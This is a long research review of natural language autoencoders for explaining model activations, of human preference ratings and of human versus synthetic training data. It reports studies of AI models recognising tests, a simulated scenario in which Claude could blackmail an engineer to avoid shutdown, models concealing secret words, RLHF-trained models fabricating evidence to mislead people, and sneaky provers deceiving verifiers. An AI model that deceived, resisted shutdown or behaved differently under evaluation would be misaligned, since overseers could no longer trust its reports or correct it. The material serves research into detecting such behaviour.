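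The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. They scaled up the difference and added it to Opus's own activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, producing endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were odd, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

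Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failure may therefore mean only that the NLA was trained at the wrong layer.

Adding a "mouse" direction might make a model write "mouse" even if it had no plan, so the researchers also tried an edit that didn't name the answer they expected. They asked Opus for a random odd number, with a note in the prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the note and applied the difference at that token. Opus gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change of the same kind. Neither version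 of the description included an instruction to choose an odd number, so compared with the rhyme experiment, this is better evidence that the activation held information Opus used in choosing. However, Opus's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

### Hidden codes and invented details

An NLA's text could be readable and still contain a code. For example, the verbalizer might use "notably" to signal to the reconstructor that the passage is about law. Paraphrasing would destroy such a code but keep the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much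 more, but shortening also removes information.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 100 per cent is the effect of substituting the description of a different conversation, the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1 per cent. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 per cent, so the pair relies somewhat on word order. One paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 25 per cent, and Denamganaï couldn't identify those paraphrases by reading them. As a further safeguard, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) considers scoring descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained with the verbalizer.

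A more serious problem is confabulation, meaning fluent claims with no basis in the input or the activation. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was right about the general theme of a text 64 per cent of the time, named people and things 28 per cent, and details such as quotations 24 per cent. Its mistakes were usually related to the text. For example, given a passage on Korean royal history, it named a historical source that was from the right dynasty but wasn't mentioned in the passage.

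Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training, while the writing got worse. However, when Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the FVE. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. These percentages overstate the confabulation if some claims are about the model rather than the text. For example, a correct statement that Opus plans to write "rabbit" would have no support in a line about a carrot.

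The same descriptions were still informative enough for a language model that saw only the description to pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues also checked that descriptions captured more than the topic, using pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The descriptions got better at distinguishing such pairs during training, even as they included more unsupported claims.

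Two groups have tried to reduce confabulation by changing the reward. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and rewarded descriptions that helped it remove the blur. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and the description rules out up and down. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the ordinary reward gives the description no credit. If the reconstructor also has a blurred copy that points roughly up and to the right, the description helps it settle on right. On three models, this change slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept most of the gain in useful information.

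In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reward claims that were true of the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about Korean classes, the baseline description wrongly named particular universities, while the one trained with the reward gave only "likely university setting". Adding the reward for only the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness. Claude could check claims about the text but not claims about what the model being explained was doing with it.

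A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this difference too noisy to judge individual claims. Lin and Chanin (2026) host NLAs for two open models on Neuronpedia, and in *Natural Language Autoencoders* they ask other researchers for evaluations that are hard to game. They also fed SAE features to a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, in what they describe as a very unscientific test.

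### Does a model recognise a test?

Anthropic tests its models in simulated situations, such as one in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model recognises the simulation, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Models sometimes mention their suspicion. Opus 4.6 didn't mention any in one transcript, but an NLA description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

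To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response, because each token needs its own description and reading all of them would have been impractical. A language model flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The researchers had checked this model against a hand-graded sample. Since nobody can observe what Opus believes, they made three kinds of change that should raise or lower its suspicion, and checked whether the share of flagged responses rose or fell accordingly.

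They first compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged 26 per cent of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, but under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, another comparison group, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned being tested.

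The researchers also intervened on Opus's activations. They took the difference between its activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and those for a matched prompt, and used this difference as a direction for evaluation awareness. Adding the direction increased the share of flagged responses on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the share.

Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a four-option chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the changes could be due to chance.

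These percentages can be compared between evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly Opus suspects a test. Checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would give more chances for a flag. In the blackmail evaluation, more responses openly mentioned a test than the NLA flagged, and even descriptions of tokens right next to such a mention showed no sign of it.

### The argument that identifying an activation doesn't explain it

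The philosophers' case against NLAs concerns the score itself. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published it in October 2026. Step by step, they argue that:

1. The score compares two activations. It never checks whether the claims in the description are true.
2. To score well, a description only has to identify the activation, by leading the reconstructor close to it.
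3. A description can do that without explaining what the activation does in the model, or while giving a false account of it.
4. An explanation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it.
5. A high score therefore doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. That takes an independent test, such as an intervention.

One example description says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. In that case, deleting the second claim wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

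Step 3 is only the claim that mostly false text can give a good reconstruction, and the NLA trained on false summaries is a clear case of this. Denamganaï tested how often a true description gets the better score. In all 320 comparisons, the NLA's description of a conversation gave a closer reconstruction than a description of a different conversation. Another model then changed one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave a closer reconstruction than the altered version only 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. Because the test used 35 conversations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 73 per cent.

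That experiment probably makes the score look worse than it is. It assumes that the NLA's original claims were true, yet Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of claims from the released NLA for the same model were unsupported or false. When the original claim is false, changing it produces another false claim, so neither version should score better. The sizes of the errors are more informative, and they show that the score is far more sensitive to wording than to a single fact. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

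Identifying an activation and explaining it are less distinct when the activation represents a plan. If Opus has already settled on "rabbit" at the line break, mentioning the rabbit helps to identify the activation and also tells the reader something about the next line. A description that mentions it would score higher even if nobody had asked for an explanation. But "the model plans to end on rabbit" and "the model has noticed that rabbits eat carrots" would get the same score if they led to the same reconstruction. The researchers had to intervene to learn that the activation affects the rhyme.

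Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influenced Opus's answers in both edits, but they argue that the evidence for this comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They add that the reward experiment doesn't settle whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers. The original researchers agree that intervention is needed. They confirmed each of their case studies by other means, and they recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses. The objection applies more strongly to the announcement, which describes the method as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text and as one that "does speak for itself".

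Their criticism of the evaluation-awareness tests is also strong. An activation that represents artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would differ between tests and real use, and would respond to more realistic wording, even if Opus did not believe it was being tested. This objection applies less to the intervention on the awareness direction, because that direction came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing. But the intervention shows only that the verbalizer mentions tests when researchers insert information about tests. None of the three experiments establishes whether the suspicion affected Opus's behavior, for example by leading it to refrain from blackmail.

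### Confirming a description by other means

According to Šekrst and Geld, the advice to confirm descriptions independently fails where it matters most. Researchers can check a description of a rhyme, but when a production model might be hiding a goal, they have no record of the true goal to compare the description with.

Some descriptions have been confirmed in real models. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but not the answers, and they found such data when they looked for it. Researchers can also plant a goal in a model and see whether investigators recover it. NLAs have helped investigators do this, but success with a planted goal may not carry over to one that arose by accident.

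Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the secret-keeping version's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these models.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They chose documents that didn't state the author's era, age or native language, and asked Qwen3-8B to infer them. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the documents. The descriptions had therefore brought out information that Qwen couldn't otherwise use. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the documents alone, so the documents did contain the information.

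Bazzani and Mossing also tested claims about why a model gave an answer. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again, which showed whether the square had caused the mistake. An LLM judge then tried to determine from an NLA description whether the square was the cause. The judge's performance improved over the first 100 steps of NLA training and then stopped improving, although the reconstruction continued to get better. None of their changes to the NLA improved the judge's performance.

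One paper suggests that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. It cites a separate 2026 study in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld propose separating an NLA's claims about an activation's role from the text that identifies the activation, and marking those claims as hypotheses until someone tests them. They also want each NLA's error rate on checkable claims published, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on the rest. To test a claim about an activation's role, they would edit the claim and rebuild the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, as in the rabbit experiment. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score did not support the claim. If they differ, researchers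 can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as expected from the claim.

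## What human ratings reward

Rebuilding activations and intervening on them both require access to the model. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer is much easier, and developers can train on those choices as they would on any preference data. The explanations that training produces depend on what the raters reward.

### Approval, understanding and accuracy

Suppose a model gets the question "Which planet has more known moons, Jupiter or Saturn?", followed by "My friend thinks it's Saturn". It answers "Saturn", and a rater compares two explanations for that answer. One is that astronomers have found more moons around Saturn than around any other planet. The other is that the model went along with the friend. When researchers delete the remark about the friend, the model answers "Jupiter", so the explanation about the friend is the accurate one. Most raters would still prefer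 the explanation about moons, because it sounds competent, the fact about Saturn is correct, and they can't see that this fact isn't why the model answered "Saturn".

Approval means the rater likes or accepts an explanation. Understanding means the explanation lets the rater predict what the model will do, for instance if nobody mentions the friend. For an explanation, accuracy is the same as faithfulness. Raters approve of the explanation about moons, but anyone who believes it will expect the model to answer "Saturn" whether or not anyone mentions the friend.

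Most experiments on human approval have tested ordinary answers, which are accurate if they are right about the world. The results apply to explanations of language models only by analogy.

### Finding out what raters prefer

A rater's click gives no reason. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method for inferring the reasons from thousands of clicks. It uses an SAE, but trains it on the text of the responses and not on a model's activations:

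1. An embedding model from OpenAI converts each of the two responses into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Subtracting one list from the other gives a list that represents how the responses differ.
3. The SAE approximates this difference with about four features out of a set of 32. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of some quality and negative if response B does.
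4. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes the difference in a phrase, such as "uses emojis".
5. A logistic regression, a simple formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, estimates how each feature affects the chance that raters choose a response.

For a single feature, the formula is:

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the raters' choices. Including length matters because raters often favour longer responses. If β is 0.5, raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.65, which raises a 50 per cent chance to 62 per cent.

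The SAEs that researchers train on activations have thousands of times as many features. But two responses to the same prompt differ in only a few ways, and Movva and colleagues found that 128 features predicted the choices no better than 32.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices, so a developer can inspect the features before paying for any labels and see which preferences the dataset could reveal. For example, if both explanations in every pair sound certain, the choices can't show whether raters prefer explanations that express some doubt.

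### Seven datasets, several tastes

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors compare responses from two models. The Reddit data comes from votes on people's comments. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people talked with language models about their values. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, and Tulu 3 is a data mixture for training an open model. For each dataset, the table shows one quality that raised a response's predicted win rate and one that lowered it, in percentage points.

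| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without swearing (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) |
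| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply with no substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal response (−34) |

Raters in different datasets sometimes had opposite preferences. Flippant jokes made raters more likely to prefer a response on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favoured responses that refused harmful requests, while LMArena's visitors voted against refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, so they may train a model on contradictory preferences. Raters also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, most people strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

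Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points, although 75 per cent of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. Judging by the examples, the raters probably disliked irrelevant answers. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent one or shop second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website got advice about renewable energy. But a model trained on the raters' choices could learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

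Raters' dislike of uncertainty matters more for explanations. Responses lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty in HH-RLHF and 10 in PRISM, and they lost 21 on LMArena for cautious, noncommittal wording. A verbalizer trained on such ratings would lose reward for describing an activation's content as unclear, and it could gain reward by making up something specific.

To measure how much of the raters' behaviour these features account for, Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model. They used AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Over the five datasets they examined most closely, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing. This share ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF. The features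 also achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that was possible with the full embeddings.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness may dominate people's choices there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore reflect what raters like when there is no objectively right answer, and don't measure how often raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one.

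Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. For 18.6 per cent of prompts in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. Bayes' rule can correct the careless mistakes that crowd workers make when rating neuron labels, but if a rater has no preference, there is no right answer to recover.

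### Reversing the votes against refusals

On LMArena, the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature usually contained one response that correctly refused a toxic request and one that complied. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 of these pairs, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data.

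The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, which is still less than half. The gain was 37 percentage points, which the paper's abstract incorrectly gives as 37 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the original data had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe responses. Its scores on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed about the same.

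The experiment measured a reward model's choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with it. In the new labels, the developers also replaced the visitors' preferences with their own judgement that the visitors had chosen badly, and they applied that judgement to a thousand pairs at once.

Correcting the labels also changed LMArena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A model's rank in human approval can therefore depend heavily on how often it refuses.

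### Do the descriptions describe the data or a model?

Movva and colleagues checked GPT-5's phrases in several ways. In one, GPT-5 mini judged which response in each of 300 new pairs had more of the quality a phrase described, and the researchers correlated its answers with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed. The standard was lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average correlation was 0.33. The feature was active in all the pairs, so the check couldn't show whether it is sometimes inactive when the described quality is present.

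The method never used the reasons that raters in Community Alignment wrote for their choices. An LLM judge compared 5,000 of these reasons with the features active in the same pair. In 60.4 per cent of cases, at least one of the four active features matched the rater's reason, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so a match doesn't prove that the feature influenced the choice. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted choices, and rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

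An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain raters' choices. In a comparison on five datasets, 28 of its 50 principles predicted those choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from the newer method. It also did not find the LMArena visitors' preference for unsafe responses. Its principles were broader, and some predicted choices that the features did not.

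All these descriptions are about how responses in the data differ and which differences go with being chosen. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause the choices. The features also don't show what a model trained on the data has learned. The relabelling experiment comes closest to showing this, because changing the labels linked to one feature changed a reward model's choices in the expected direction, but it doesn't show how the reward model represents refusals internally. Finding that out requires looking at a model's activations, as *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does when it builds a reward model from SAE features of a language model.

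### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The best-known experiments on this question are now disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, including teachers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program.

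For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for coding. Students in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

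Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
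| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. One argument about academic publishing quoted made-up statistics, and the person checking it wrote that they showed the answer was correct. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the student's first test.

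As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers from these models than from the models trained on approval. But in the reading task, this reward did not encourage good arguments. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and people tended to choose "unsure".

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the original study's code. They concluded that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and may account for much of the result. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. Wen maintains that the setup was realistic, according to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via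 RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

The figures in the table therefore can't be used to estimate what ordinary RLHF does. They do show that people under time pressure can find one model's wrong answers much more convincing than another's. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The more recent *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a receiver's beliefs. With a stubborn receiver, the average shift in belief rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Nearly every game contained false information when the receiver was stubborn, compared with 73 per cent when the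 receiver was neutral. The receivers had profiles set by the researchers and were not paid raters, who could also mark a model down for a lie they noticed.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's solutions harder for people to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. When they rewarded only a correct final answer, the models' accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

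The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, with about a thousandth of its computing power in the main runs. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover is told to be either helpful, by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, by writing wrong ones that do. Its reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average of a batch:

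| Solution | Reward when helpful | Reward when sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so it learned to spot the sneaky prover's tricks. The helpful prover got better at maths, and by the end contractors could judge its solutions as well as those of the untrained model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The contractors also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may be flawed.

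The researchers also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct. In the early rounds, the prover learned to fool the verifier, and the share of its training solutions that were correct fell below 20 per cent. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, and some resisted for a whole run. Rewarding a prover for being convincing is thus less dangerous when the judge has already learned from attempts to deceive it. In another pilot study, also flawed, there was no sign that this version made solutions easier for people to judge.

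Legibility differs from explanation as this reference uses the word. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right, regardless of how the model reached it. They suggest letting one model solve a problem in whatever way works best and training another to write a clear proof. That proof could be correct in every step without revealing anything about how the first model found the answer.

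### The argument that ratings select for persuasion

The case against training explanations on human ratings can now be set out in steps:

1. A rater sees the explanation but not the computation it describes.
2. The rating therefore depends on visible qualities, such as directness, confidence and good sense.
3. An explanation can have all of these qualities and be false of the model.
4. Training makes explanations with high ratings more likely, and a model can often acquire the visible qualities more easily than it can become accurate.
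5. Training on ratings therefore tends to make explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate.

The argument doesn't assume that raters are indifferent to the truth. Suppose they approve of explanations at these rates:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 80% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 45% | 35% |

Accuracy adds 10 points, while polish adds 35. If a model's accuracy is hard to improve, most of its reward will come from polish.

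Step 1 is too strong for feature labels, because a rater can compare a label with the texts that activate the feature. In OpenAI's 2023 study, people preferred the neuron descriptions that scored well, so their ratings carried some information about accuracy. But step 4 is about what happens when explanations are trained to win ratings, and nobody had trained these descriptions that way. Thousands of training steps apply far more pressure toward high ratings than picking the better of two drafts does. The argument is strongest for explanations of why a model gave an answer, because a rater has nothing to compare them with.

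Better raters would help only to a limited extent. An expert on the solar system would be even more likely to approve of the explanation about moons, because they would know that its astronomy is correct.

### Tying the rating to an outcome

Defenders of human feedback can reply that researchers don't have to train on approval. They can ask people to use an explanation to predict the model's next answer, then run the model and reward the explanation if the prediction was right. This turns simulatability from a test into a training signal. People who read that the model went along with the friend will correctly predict "Jupiter" once the remark is removed, so that explanation is rewarded. People who read the explanation about moons will predict "Saturn", so it gets no reward, however much they like it.

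This outcome is also unusually easy to check, because running the model shows what it will answer next. Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, needed problems with known answers, and they expect their method to be less useful where such answers are hard to obtain.

Recent evidence suggests that training on what people do with an explanation can work. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 3.6 trained to write explanations that lead people to good decisions. In a randomised experiment, people who read these explanations decided correctly an estimated 63.7 per cent of the time. The method did over 8 per cent better than alternatives that included training on verifiable rewards and on feedback from another model. However, the method rewarded good decisions, so an explanation could score well by being useful without being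 faithful. Rewarding explanations that help predict the model's next answer ties the reward to the model itself.

Even then, a false explanation can earn the reward if it predicts the same answers as the true one on the questions asked, as with the email model and customers who use both exclamation marks and capitals. To expose the explanation about moons, someone has to ask a question that the friend answers wrongly or not at all, and they have to suspect the friend's influence to think of asking it. A model could also learn to fill its explanations with hints about its likely answers, which would help people predict it without telling them why it behaves as it does.

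Predictions also cost more to collect from people than ratings do, and training would need many of them for each of thousands of explanations. Developers would probably have language models make the predictions instead, which could produce explanations that help models more than people. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training against a small model did carry over to human readers, but only on school maths, where every solution could be checked against a correct answer.

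## Human and synthetic training data compared by cost, quality and mixture

The money for one human rating or prediction could buy many synthetic ones. If a human example costs $1 and a synthetic one costs 1 cent, the same money buys 100 synthetic examples. Whether human or synthetic data is the better buy depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

A developer can compare human and synthetic data by training one model on 1,000 human examples and another on 1,000 synthetic ones, to see which kind of example improves a model more. The developer can also spend the same amount on each kind. If $1,000 buys either 1,000 human examples or 100,000 synthetic ones, the synthetic data can produce the better model even if each example helps less. A third option is to keep the total at 1,000 examples and replace 100, 500 or 900 of the human ones with synthetic ones, to see how many human examples the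 model needs.

Studies can seem to contradict each other because they make different comparisons. None of the main studies trained a model to explain another model's internals, so their results are only a guide for that purpose.

### What a fixed budget buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred response in every preference pair, then applied DPO using the same pairs.

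The human pairs came from existing datasets, mainly HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines to compare assistants' answers, and OpenAI's TL;DR dataset of summaries. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama wrote conversations and posts as randomly chosen personas, then wrote two candidate responses to each. Qwen3-32B compared the two responses 32 times, in random order, and the majority vote became the label.

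The researchers estimated the cost of a human pair at $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful responses from models. This is therefore a rough estimate of what new data would cost. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. Nearly all of the synthetic cost was for the 32 votes. Writing the helpfulness data cost about $16, and judging it cost $1,053.

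| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

A different language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored the trained models by comparing their responses on 2,048 prompts with reference responses from the human datasets. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's response over the reference.

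The models trained on synthetic data made most of their progress on helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, Llama and Qwen stopped improving. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 0.876 to 0.794, and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues think that further examples from one small generator and one judge contained little new information.

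Spending up to $1,000 on HelpSteer3 had hardly any effect, which is unsurprising because it bought at most 769 pairs. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The researchers tested no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task, so human data could have caught up anywhere in that range. They also didn't test synthetic data from a stronger generator, which $13,000 could easily have paid for. The results show that human data can beat the output of an 8-billion-parameter model, but not whether it can beat the best synthetic data available for the same money.

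Human data never caught up with synthetic data in training Qwen to summarise. Qwen's win rate was 0.41 before any training and fell to 0.20 after training on 230 human pairs. It took about 6,000 human pairs, costing $7,800, to bring the win rate back to 0.42, and 12,000 pairs raised it to only 0.53. Qwen did better with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data. Since $300 buys about 15,500 synthetic pairs, that dataset was roughly similar in size to the 12,000 human pairs, so synthetic data seems to have been better for the same number of pairs as well as for the same money.

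The human datasets also differed greatly from one another. Models trained on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments ranked by readers' votes, did worse than the untrained model in all three families. Readers vote for comments that are funny or that appear early, and a forum comment doesn't read like an assistant's answer. Restricting SHP to serious question-and-answer forums and to clear differences in votes didn't close the gap. Anthropic's helpfulness dataset came out between SHP and HelpSteer3, although the test prompts were drawn from it. (The paper's appendix, unlike its main text, states that this dataset served only for evaluation.)

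### Splitting $13,000 between the two

One might expect a mixture to combine the strengths of both sources. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by spending between 95 and 99 per cent of $13,000 on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. With the 99/1 split on helpfulness:

$12,870 ÷ $1.30 = 9,900 human pairs

$130 ÷ $0.0102 ≈ 12,700 synthetic pairs

Spending one per cent of the budget on synthetic data therefore buys more than half of the dataset. Spending a little more of the budget on it makes the human pairs a small minority.

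| Split of the money, human/synthetic | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Synthetic share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 9,900 | 12,700 | 56% |
| 95/5 | 9,500 | 63,700 | 87% |
| 90/10 (not tested) | 9,000 | 127,500 | 93% |

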